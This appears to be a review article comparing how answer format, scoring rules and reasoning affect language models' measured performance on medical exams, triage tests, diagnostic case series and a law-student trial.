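For each form of answer, another version of the prompt told the model to think between a pair of tags before answering. This appeared to make some models much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 55.2% to 35.4% by letter and from 62.7% to 26.9% on lists, but its short-answer score fell by less than two points. If reasoning had made its medical judgement worse, that score should have fallen noticeably too.

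The paper reports the average list length both with empty lists counted as zero and with them excluded, so dividing the first figure by the second gives the share of replies in which the software found a readable list. On MedQA with the step-by-step prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.08 items with empty lists included and 2.92 without them, so only $1.08/2.92 = 37\%$ of replies had a readable list. The right answer appeared in 27.9% of all replies, which is 75% of those with a readable list. With the ordinary prompt, 98% of replies had a readable list, and about 75% of these also contained the right answer.

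The model was therefore just as accurate when it produced a list that the software could read. The other three question sets give nearly the same result, so missing lists explain almost the whole fall. By the same calculation, they also explain nearly all of the 29-point fall for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

The researchers give no such count for letters, so the cause of the 20-point fall there is less certain. Some models clearly reached the token limit before finishing. With the step-by-step letter prompt, m1's replies averaged 8,185 tokens against a limit of 8,192, so it hit the limit on almost every question, and its accuracy fell by about eight points. Qwen2.5 7B instead rose from 18.0% to 49.1% on MedQA when told to think first. Its starting score was below chance, so the gain probably came from putting its letters where the software looked for them rather than from reasoning.

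Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have these failures. The instruction lowered its letter score by less than a point and its short-answer score by about one point. The model already reasons before answering, so it had little to gain from being asked to.

### Models trained on multiple choice

If training a model to answer exam questions by letter makes its knowledge depend on seeing the options, the model should do badly when it has to write its own answer. The models below all started from Qwen2.5 7B. Their scores are averages over the four question sets, and a language model graded the short answers and lists.

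| Model | Training | Letter | Short answer | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No extra medical training | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| m1 | Imitates DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on exam questions | 39.3% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | Imitates synthetic medical reasoning | 17.8% | 3.8% | 35.7% |
| AlphaMed | Rewarded for the right letter | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| Researchers' letter model | Rewarded for the right letter | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
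| Researchers' imitation model | Imitates reasoning that ends in a letter | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Researchers' list model | Imitates reasoning that ends in a list | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |

AlphaMed's results seem to confirm the worry. On MedQA alone, it scored 69.9% when answering by letter but 5.5% by short answer. The model it started from scored 45.9% by short answer. Lost medical knowledge can't explain a drop that large, because AlphaMed did far better at choosing letters on nearly the same questions. Telling it to think first also raised its MedQA short-answer score to 25.2%. Much of the drop must come from how it responds to a request for a written answer.

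But the researchers' own letter model was trained on the same questions, also with rewards for the right letter, and it did well with short answers. They suggest the models may differ because AlphaMed trained for about twice as long and only their model was also rewarded for correct formatting. Their further experiments make both explanations doubtful. Doubling the training left the short-answer score at 45.1%, and dropping the format reward left it at 46.2%. So training on letters doesn't necessarily make a model worse at written answers, and nobody has explained why it did so in AlphaMed.

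The list model, by contrast, kept writing lists when asked for a letter or a short answer, and the software could not extract an answer from them. Its 1.2% score on short answers is therefore almost no evidence of its medical knowledge.

The first version of the paper concluded that models trained by reward (reinforcement learning) cope better with new formats than models trained by imitation. The revised version, *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, concludes nearly the reverse, that imitation is more stable and reinforcement learning is often more brittle, depending heavily on the reward. The first version's results don't firmly support either conclusion, since each method produced one model that handled every format and another that failed at some. The revision also defines answer-format robustness as the ability to stay correct across formats, and reports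 values from 35% to 100% for the 15 models.

### MedQA cases with more than one right answer

A written answer can also lose marks when a question has several reasonable answers but the answer key lists only one. Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested this on 1,149 MedQA questions for which experts had recorded the valid answers. They used exact match to mark free-form lists from one of their trained models, first against the official answer alone and then against all the valid ones.

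When only the official answer counted, 233 lists were right. Accepting the experts' other answers added 43 and raised accuracy from 20.3% to 24.0%. This correction is too small to account for a 40-point gap between letters and short answers. The true correction is probably somewhat larger, because exact match will have missed valid answers that were worded differently.

Of the 233 lists, 133 contained every valid answer. For 78 of those 133, the question had only one valid answer, so any list with a correct answer was complete. The other 55 are better evidence that a model can list several acceptable answers, which a doctor considering a diagnosis might find more useful than a single letter.

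### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

When a patient asks for advice, the most important part of the answer is often how soon to get help, a decision doctors call triage. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and submitted each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the case included a remark that might sway the judgement.

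The prompt told the service to use only the information in the message, explain its view in at most 150 words, and choose one letter:

- A: monitor at home.
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks.
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- D: go to the emergency room now.

It had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question first.

The service under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending something less urgent than D. It also told 65% of the patients who could safely stay at home to see a doctor. The 52% figure received wide press coverage, but it comes from 33 of 64 replies about two conditions. The service under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in 5 of 32.

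During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. The service chose the emergency room in all 128 replies. Including these cases lowers the under-triage rate to 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate for emergencies in general, since one asthma case produced most of the errors. A peer reviewer pointed out that the 960 replies weren't really 960 separate tests, because most of the variations hardly affected the result.

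The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of an inhaler. In the version with test results, oxygen was low, carbon dioxide was slightly raised, and the patient could exhale at only about 60% of their usual best rate. Together, these results suggest that breathing may soon fail. The service wrote that the patient could still speak in full sentences and wasn't using the neck muscles to breathe, recommended prompt medical attention, and chose C. In the ketoacidosis case, it sometimes chose C even after naming the condition and warning that it could get worse.

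In the printed examples, the advice in the explanations was not urgent enough, and neither were the letter answers. This matters to the later dispute because one defence of the service is that the letter hid good advice. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, said the service failed to match its advice to the danger it had identified.

The symptom-only version of the asthma case is harder to judge. Its prompt left out vital signs and laboratory results, including the raised carbon dioxide, but the expected answer was still D. The service chose a less urgent letter in 15 of 16 replies, and some of those choices are easier to defend than the ones it made when it had the results.

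### Whether tidy cases are a best case

A reviewer asked Ramaswamy and colleagues either to let the service answer freely and then sort its answers into the four levels, or to name the forced choice as a limitation. The published study kept the letter answers. The researchers replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effects of race, gender and the other variations. They also argued that tidy, complete cases are the easiest, so errors on real patients' messages would probably be at least as common.

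Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, dispute that last step. They agree that patients leave things out and describe symptoms badly, but patients can also answer follow-up questions, which the prompt ruled out. Missing details might make the advice worse, but asking about them might improve it. They're right that the net effect isn't obvious, but it doesn't follow that real conversations go better, and neither study tested any.

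An OpenAI spokesperson similarly told Pulse, a British publication for family doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the service and that the company keeps updating the model. In a statement carried by Digital Health Insights, Ashwin Ramaswamy stressed that the service did well on textbook emergencies but struggled when the danger was less obvious.

### The asthma case without letters

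Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia. In one experiment, they presented the same facts about an asthma attack 25 times requiring a letter as the answer and 25 times allowing free text. A third version restored all the original study's instructions. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

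| Model | Reasoning | Forced letter | Free text | All original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | On | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | On | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 12 of 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The differences for the first three models are far too large to be due to chance. On this prompt, asking for a letter was enough to change the advice from potentially life-saving to potentially fatal. The other instructions, such as the word limit and the ban on questions, had little effect when the researchers added them one at a time.

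The scale may be part of the reason, because it has no option for same-day care between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency now". In free text, a model can recommend same-day care and an emergency visit if the inhaler stops working, and a grader then has to decide which level that advice matches. If graders tend to round such advice up, the free-text scores will look better than the letter scores even when the underlying judgement is the same.

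The wording of the case mattered as much as the letter format. The researchers wrote three versions of the asthma message: structured, realistic (in everyday language) and very short. When forced to answer with a letter, all five models chose emergency care in every run of the short version. GPT-5.2 chose it in none of five runs of the structured version and four of five runs of the realistic one. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in all five structured runs and none of the five realistic ones. So a forced letter doesn't always produce the error, and the Claude models can make it too.

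### Seventeen cases and the original prompts

The broader comparison used 17 cases, from hay fever to stroke. When the models had to answer with a letter, they chose the right level 63.6% of the time. When they received only a message like one a patient might type, with no system prompt and no instructions about the answer, accuracy rose to 70.1%. The reported p-value of 0.015 overstates the evidence, because the test treats 170 combinations of model, case and wording as separate observations even though they come from only 17 cases.

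Even in the better condition, the models were wrong about three times in ten. The accuracy figures don't separate advice that was too relaxed from advice that was too cautious, a distinction that matters much more to a patient than average accuracy. On the realistic asthma message, correct answers rose from 12 of 25 to 20 of 25, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still got only two of five right without answer letters.

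The study's materials and grading also have weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT Codex 5.3 wrote the cases and patient messages under the direction of one of the researchers, who reviewed them for accuracy. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were both also being tested, graded the free-text advice. They agreed on 94.7% of the replies, but they could easily both tend to read hedged advice as more urgent than a doctor or a frightened patient would.

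The researchers also ran some of the original study's exact prompts, and the results fit poorly with their paper's title. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in all 16 symptom-only versions of the asthma case, with the forced letter and all the other instructions in place. ChatGPT Health had chosen it in one of the 16. Since the format was the same, the difference must come from the model or from how OpenAI had set up the service. Ramaswamy and colleagues logged the model behind ChatGPT Health as a thinking version of GPT-5 mini, which is smaller than GPT-5.2.

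Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse on these prompts than on the researchers' own. It chose emergency care in seven of the 16 asthma versions and nine of the 16 ketoacidosis versions. It was right in all eight ketoacidosis versions that lacked the remark meant to sway it, but in only one of the eight that included it. According to the paper's abstract, the models correctly triaged ketoacidosis in every trial, but that is true only of the cases the researchers created.

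They then took one of the original asthma prompts and removed the instructions about the answer, in two stages. If the format had caused the under-triage, the advice should have become more urgent, but it did not for any of the five models. GPT-5.2 had chosen emergency care with the full prompt and recommended the next level down in all four runs without the instructions. Across all five models, the graders classed only one of the 20 free-text replies as emergency advice. For ketoacidosis, Claude Opus 4.6's advice became more urgent, while that of most other models became less urgent.

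This second test is small, with two runs per arrangement and one version of each case, but it shows that free text doesn't always produce the right advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have good evidence that requiring a letter answer can cause an error the model doesn't make in its own words, and that a single prompt is a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. They haven't shown that ChatGPT Health's errors arose this way. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the replication.

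### Reasoning, or the company that made the model

In the 25-run asthma test, the three models that failed when answering by letter all used reasoning, and the two that passed did not. ChatGPT Health, which also ran on a reasoning model, fits this pattern. One possible reason is that a model that reasons about four definitions can list reassuring signs and then reject the most serious definition, as ChatGPT Health did when it cited the patient's full sentences and neck muscles.

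But the reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, and the others all came from Anthropic, so the test can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the companies' models. The results from the 17 cases are also evidence against the idea that reasoning makes models especially vulnerable to forced letters, because the models without reasoning gained the most when natural messages replaced the letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 14.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 10.6, while GPT-5.2 gained 4.1, Gemini 3 Flash gained 3.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.6.

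Running the Claude models on the same asthma prompts with extended thinking would be a much better test and would cost little. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all five runs of the realistic version without extended thinking, so at least some of these errors can occur without a long chain of thought.

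## Open cases and professional work judged by experts

In an open case, a model reads about a patient and writes a diagnosis or recommends what to do next. It has no answer options to choose from, so a gain from reasoning can't come from them. The result depends more on the marking, especially on whether extra wrong suggestions lower the score.

### 143 puzzles from a medical journal

Since the 1950s, researchers have tested diagnostic programs on the clinicopathological conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are detailed accounts of difficult patients whose diagnosis doctors eventually established. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's o1, on 143 of these cases. The preprint, posted in December 2024, was titled *Superhuman performance of a large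 language model on the reasoning tasks*.

For each case, o1-preview wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses. Two physicians scored each list on the Bond scale from 0 to 5, where 5 means the list includes the exact diagnosis and 4 means it includes something very close. The right diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and came first in 52%. Counting very close and helpful suggestions as well raises the first figure to 97.9%. All three percentages describe the same lists, so each is hard to interpret without its scoring rule.

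The two physicians agreed on 84% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. They also rated o1-preview's choice of the next test in 136 of the cases, judging it correct in 87.5%, helpful in 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. They agreed on 87% of the choices they both scored, but kappa was only 0.26, because both rated almost every choice correct and so would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance.

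The cases are public, so o1-preview may have seen some of them in training. It scored slightly higher on cases from before its training cutoff (79.8%) than on later ones (73.5%), but the difference was not significant. Judging from the percentages, only 34 cases came after the cutoff, so the difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, and memory could have contributed nothing or quite a lot.

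Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on the 70 cases for which physicians had scored GPT-4's answers in an earlier study. O1-preview's list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of cases, and GPT-4's did in 72.9%. O1-preview did better on 17 cases and worse on five. This is good evidence that models have improved at diagnosis without answer options, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because GPT-4 was an older model that differed in much more than reasoning training.

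### Thorough notes and management plans

Brodeur and colleagues also used 20 virtual patients from a teaching programme and scored how well each written answer documented its reasoning, on a ten-point scale. O1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, GPT-4 on 47 of 80, attending (senior) physicians on 28 of 80, and doctors in training on 16 of 72. A more important measure is the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that are dangerous to overlook, in each initial list. O1-preview's median was 92%, not significantly higher than that of GPT-4 or either group of doctors. O1-preview was clearly better at documenting its reasoning, but it is uncertain whether it was also better at including the dangerous diagnoses, since that comparison used only 18 cases.

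Two further sets came from earlier trials in which physicians worked either with GPT-4 or with conventional resources. The table gives the median scores.

| | o1-preview | GPT-4 alone | Physicians with GPT-4 | Physicians with conventional resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five management cases | 89% | 42% | 41% | 34% |
| Six diagnostic cases | 97% | 92% | 76% | 74% |

The paper's most striking result is on management, where o1-preview scored 55 points higher than physicians. Each case included a series of questions about the next steps for a patient, and 25 experts helped to write and agree on the scoring. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a response by allenlimd, argues that the gap can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better. A scoring sheet that gives points for each step mentioned would favour a model that lists every possible step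 over a doctor who lists only the important ones.

That objection is weaker against the comparison with GPT-4. GPT-4 can also write long answers, and it scored no better than the physicians who used it, so something other than length probably explains most of o1-preview's 41-point lead. The cause could be reasoning, newer training or a more exhaustive style. The study can't separate these explanations, and it included only five cases.

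The models are less likely to have memorised the six diagnostic cases, which have never been publicly released. On these cases, o1-preview scored 4.4 points above GPT-4 after statistical adjustment, with a confidence interval from −19 to 28. GPT-4 was already near the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. o1-preview's 20-point lead over physicians with conventional resources narrowly missed statistical significance. On another five cases, which asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test result, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4 overall.

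### Seventy-six patients in an emergency department

The strongest experiment in the paper used the unedited records of 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full version of o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians each listed up to five diagnoses at three points: when the patient arrived, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

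| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

O1 beat the better of the two physicians by nine patients on arrival, eight after the assessment and two on admission. The paper reports significant differences only at the first two stages. Two physicians are too few to represent the profession, and their scores differed by up to nine points.

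Blinding matters here because graders might score a list higher or lower if it sounds like a computer wrote it. Brodeur and colleagues asked the two graders to guess the source of each list and concluded that the blinding had worked, because one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of lists and the other for 94.4%. However, the first grader guessed correctly on 15.2% of all lists, so about 93% of that grader's actual guesses were right. The blinding was therefore incomplete, since this grader could recognise the author of roughly one list in six. That is too few to explain a 12-point lead on arrival unless the grader was heavily biased. The graders also gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, although disagreements between neighbouring scores would matter less.

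GPT-4o is the study's closest control for reasoning. It came from the same company as o1 and was given the same records, and the same graders scored its answers. O1 did better overall, and at each separate point it was either nominally ahead or about level. Because the two models were also trained differently, the comparison is suggestive evidence that reasoning helps with real records but doesn't measure how much.

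The task was also narrower than the news coverage implied. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the press release's claim about "emergency room decisions", because the doctors and models had only given second opinions on a diagnosis. Emergency doctors often spend more effort deciding how urgently to act than on diagnosis, and the dispute over ChatGPT Health concerns that judgement of urgency. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the results show the models' diagnostic performance isn't just an artefact of written test cases. He added that this doesn't mean deploying the models would improve care, and that they depend on information somebody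 else has gathered.

### Twenty-one models that did badly on lists

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), published in *JAMA Network Open* two weeks before the *Science* paper, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study tested 21 models, from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, an online medical reference. Each case included a history, an examination and some test results, followed by questions about possible diagnoses, further tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Models did best on the final diagnosis, but they often failed more than 80% of the questions about possible diagnoses.

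The models wrote free text, but the questions included answer options. The researchers presented the questions exactly as they appear in the manual, which asks the reader to select all the answers that apply. Medical students then matched the replies to the manual's options, with one student judging each reply. A reply passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one.

This rule makes questions with many correct answers very hard. If a model has an independent 85% chance of judging each of ten options correctly, it gets the whole set right only $0.85^{10} \approx 20\%$ of the time. A model can therefore fail 80% of such questions while being right about most of the individual diagnoses.

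The study's main score suggests that something like this happened. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in five areas as the corners of a pentagon and divided its area by that of a perfect pentagon. If $a_1$ to $a_5$ are the accuracies in order around the pentagon, the score is

$$S = \frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}$$

A model with 20% accuracy on possible diagnoses and 100% on everything else would score 0.68. Yet Grok 4 scored 0.78, and the 11 models the researchers classed as reasoning models averaged 0.76, so the accuracies behind these scores must include credit for partly right answers. With that credit, accuracy was about 21 points lower on possible diagnoses than on the final diagnosis. This is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than it appears from the failure rates.

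### Task, scoring or model?

The choice of models can't explain why the two studies disagree, because Rao and colleagues tested both o1 and GPT-4o. But the studies score answers very differently. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and a model lists pneumonia, heart failure, a blood clot in the lung and asthma. On the Bond scale, this list gets full marks because it includes the true diagnosis. Under the *JAMA Network Open* rule, it fails if asthma isn't in the answer key, or if the key also includes a collapsed lung.

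Both rules reflect something doctors care about, since a list that includes the correct diagnosis can help them find it, and too many wrong entries lead to unnecessary tests. The emergency experiment capped lists at five diagnoses, which limited padding, but a model that listed five still lost no points if four were wrong.

Scarce information explains some of the difference between early and late questions. In the emergency records, which were scored the same way throughout, o1 scored 14.5 points lower at patient arrival than at admission, and the two physicians scored 24 and 20 points lower. In the MSD cases, the early question also tends to have more correct answers than the final one, so a model would score lower on it under an all-or-nothing rule even with the same information.

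Rao and colleagues attribute the weakness to models settling on one answer too soon, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. That may be true, but their study included no clinicians for comparison. Script concordance tests, in which test-takers judge how a new finding should change a doctor's view of a diagnosis, address this more directly.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a 2026 comparison of hospital records for poisoned patients, found almost the reverse pattern. DeepSeek averaged a near-perfect 4.98 for its lists of possible diagnoses, but physicians did significantly better on the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to include the right diagnosis on its list but not rank it first, which is different from settling on an answer too soon. The study compared whole products with doctors, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

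### Reasoning models against the rest

In the 21-model study, the reasoning models averaged 0.76 on the pentagon score and the others averaged 0.67. The score is an area, so it grows roughly with the square of the accuracies, and this nine-point gap corresponds to only about five points of accuracy. In the researchers' analysis of individual questions, the advantage was four points.

Even those four points are weak evidence about reasoning. Rao and colleagues left reasoning off in models where it was optional, so some models in the "reasoning" group may have answered without much of it. That group also contained most of the newest models, so the comparison mainly shows that newer models did better. GPT-4.5, which they classed as non-reasoning, finished in the top cluster with Grok 4 and GPT-5.

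A smaller multicentre study, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, found less benefit from reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o each diagnosed 30 of 47 cases (64%) correctly. The reasoning models, except for o3-mini at its high setting, did slightly better than their general-purpose counterparts, but the differences were not significant. With only 47 cases, each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a gain as large as those on multiple-choice exams. The study compares more closely related models than most do, and its results don't support the idea that reasoning greatly improves performance on real cases.

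### Microsoft's panel of virtual doctors

A developer can also use more computation by running a model many times in different roles. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) does this by simulating a panel of physicians. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, and *Science* published the peer-reviewed study on 22 October 2026.

The test turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or program starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Each visit and test adds to an estimated bill. Within the orchestrator, some virtual doctors propose diagnoses, and others look for weaknesses in them, choose the next question or test, and revise the conclusions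 as results arrive.

Antipov (2026) writes in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, a Russian report on the published study, that GPT-5 diagnosed 78.9% of the cases correctly without the orchestrator and 83.2% with it. The underlying model is the same, so the 4.3-point gain comes from the extra computation and the way the orchestrator organises it.

On 304 cases, 4.3 points is about 13 patients. If each system ran once, the difference would be significant under McNemar's test only if fewer than about 44 cases switched between right and wrong in either direction. The gain is probably real but small. It also doesn't measure the value of GPT-5's own reasoning, which was available in both conditions. Measuring that would require running GPT-5 with as little reasoning as possible.

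The physicians got 22.3% right without reference materials and 36.1% with textbooks and the internet. GPT-5 alone accounts for about nine-tenths of the orchestrator's 47-point lead over the physicians who could look things up. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) likewise reports that stronger base models produced most of the improvement and that the orchestrator added to it. Microsoft tried models from five companies, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best.

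#### What the physicians could and couldn't do

Microsoft first publicised the system in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), claiming up to 85% accuracy, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. Medical Economics noted that those physicians had no access to textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. In the published study, physicians could use reference materials, and the system was 2.3 times as accurate as they were.

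The comparison still disadvantages the doctors, who were general practitioners, hospital doctors and emergency doctors working alone. Patients this puzzling would normally see specialists or a team, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study included no specialist teams. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the orchestrator got 80.3% right and the physicians 46.8%, so the rarity of the journal's cases doesn't explain the whole lead.

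The extra accuracy could also cost more. With no spending limit, the orchestrator ordered tests costing an estimated $5,431 per case, compared with $4,725 for the physicians. When the system tracked its spending more strictly, the estimate fell to $2,241 at 80.9% accuracy, then to $1,303 at 79.6%. The cheapest setting was barely more accurate than GPT-5 alone, so any advantage would come from ordering fewer tests.

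GPT-5 scored 78.9% on a harder task than the one on which o1-preview scored 78.3%, so the similar scores don't mean that nothing improved. Both used cases from the same journal, but GPT-5 had to find out the details and commit to a diagnosis, while o1-preview received the details all at once and got credit if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on its list. O1-preview's first choice was right 52% of the time, which is a closer comparison, though the cases and graders still differ.

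The test is easier than medical practice in several ways. Every patient in the complex set had a disease, so failing to recognise harmless symptoms wouldn't lower a system's score. Nobody had to examine a patient or interpret a vague reply. All 15 researchers work for Microsoft and own shares in it, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently repeated the results. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will receive their usual care and also talk to the system, and specialists will compare its conclusions with the doctors'. The study will test the system's accuracy on real patients, but it can't show whether using the system helps them get better, because the system won't determine their care.

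### Professionals working with a model

A model that does well alone may not help the person using it. The six diagnostic cases in the *Science* paper came from a randomised trial of 50 physicians, half of whom could use GPT-4. Those with access did not score significantly higher than those without. Both groups scored well below GPT-4 alone, so having access to the model evidently didn't lead physicians to use its answers.

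GPT-4 is not a reasoning model, and Brodeur and colleagues didn't repeat the trials with o1-preview, which they tested only on its own. Physicians might gain more from a stronger model, especially on management, where GPT-4 added little to what they already knew. But a better model would change little if physicians tend to keep their first opinion whatever the model writes.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six realistic legal tasks with o1-preview (a reasoning model), with Vincent AI (a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers), or with no AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, whereas earlier research with GPT-4 had mostly not shown such an improvement. They also raised productivity significantly in five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview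 and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. These gains were especially large for complex work such as drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints.

This trial is better evidence of practical value than any exam score because the students had to produce the documents themselves. However, it had no group using a comparable OpenAI model without reasoning. The contrast with GPT-4 comes from a different study, and o1-preview was also a newer model. Vincent AI's similar gains suggest that looking up the law can help about as much as whatever o1-preview added.

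The two tools differed more in their mistakes. O1-preview deepened the students' legal analysis but also introduced some hallucinations, such as made-up legal material. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. A marker may reward the deeper analysis and take off a few points for an invented case, but a lawyer who cites that case in a court filing can face sanctions, and the client may lose.

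## Consistency, confidence and whether the written reasoning can be trusted

A doctor or lawyer who consults a model usually sees one reply. An average score doesn't show how bad a single reply can be, whether the model's stated confidence helps identify wrong answers, or whether the steps it writes are how it reached its answer. In many tests reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate, but it can also make models less likely to respond that a question has no answer.

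### The worst of several replies

In worst-of-k scoring, the tester collects several replies to one question, scores each one, and calculates the lowest score to expect on average when k of them are drawn at random.

Suppose a model answers a question about a drug interaction ten times, scoring 0.8 on nine replies and 0.2 on the other. Its average is 0.74. Five replies drawn at random include the bad one half the time, so the worst-of-five score is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, and the worst-of-ten score is 0.2. A second model that scores 0.7 every time has a lower average but a higher score on the worst of two or more replies (0.70 against 0.68 for two). A hospital where hundreds of patients ask about the same interaction would probably be safer with the second model.

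HealthBench includes a test of this kind. OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1 marks replies to its 5,000 conversations against about 48,000 criteria. OpenAI has published average scores for GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, and for six models that reason first. The Hard set contains 1,000 of the most difficult conversations.

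| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 37.8% | 4.0% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% |

All six reasoning models beat GPT-4o when there were no answer options. Reasoning can't be the only cause, because GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, also beat this version of GPT-4o. The gaps were smaller on the criteria that physicians validated most thoroughly, where all seven models scored between 82.6% and 92.8%.

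The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench is a third lower than average performance, and that models still don't reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing context. If o3 lost a third of its score, it would fall to about 40%, which is still above GPT-4o's average. So a reasoning model can be much better than an older model even at its worst and still be too erratic to use unsupervised. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that on HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark, GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access, though this comparison measures average quality rather than worst-case performance.

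*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied worst-of-k scoring to 60 open-ended clinical cases, with ten replies per model and case. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for k from 1 to 3, but about 0.4 at k = 10. OpenAI's o3 was already near 0.4 at k = 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds of their scores by k = 10. Long reasoning evidently doesn't prevent an occasional very poor reply.

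These drops may exaggerate how much the replies varied, because the lowest of ten marks also reflects the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of good replies, there is a 40% chance that it will fail at least one of ten good replies. The grader, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the models tested. The top scorer, MedGPT, comes from Medlinker, which employs the study's first author. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.10 for diagnosing common conditions, so low that something probably went wrong with its replies or their marking.

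Multiple-choice answers vary much less. Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, put about 75 questions to models a second time. Claude Opus 4 changed 1.4% of its answers without extended thinking and 2.7% with it. The test can't show whether reasoning makes answers less stable, because the difference is about one question and Anthropic's software required a higher randomness setting when thinking was on.

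### How far a new fact should move a diagnosis

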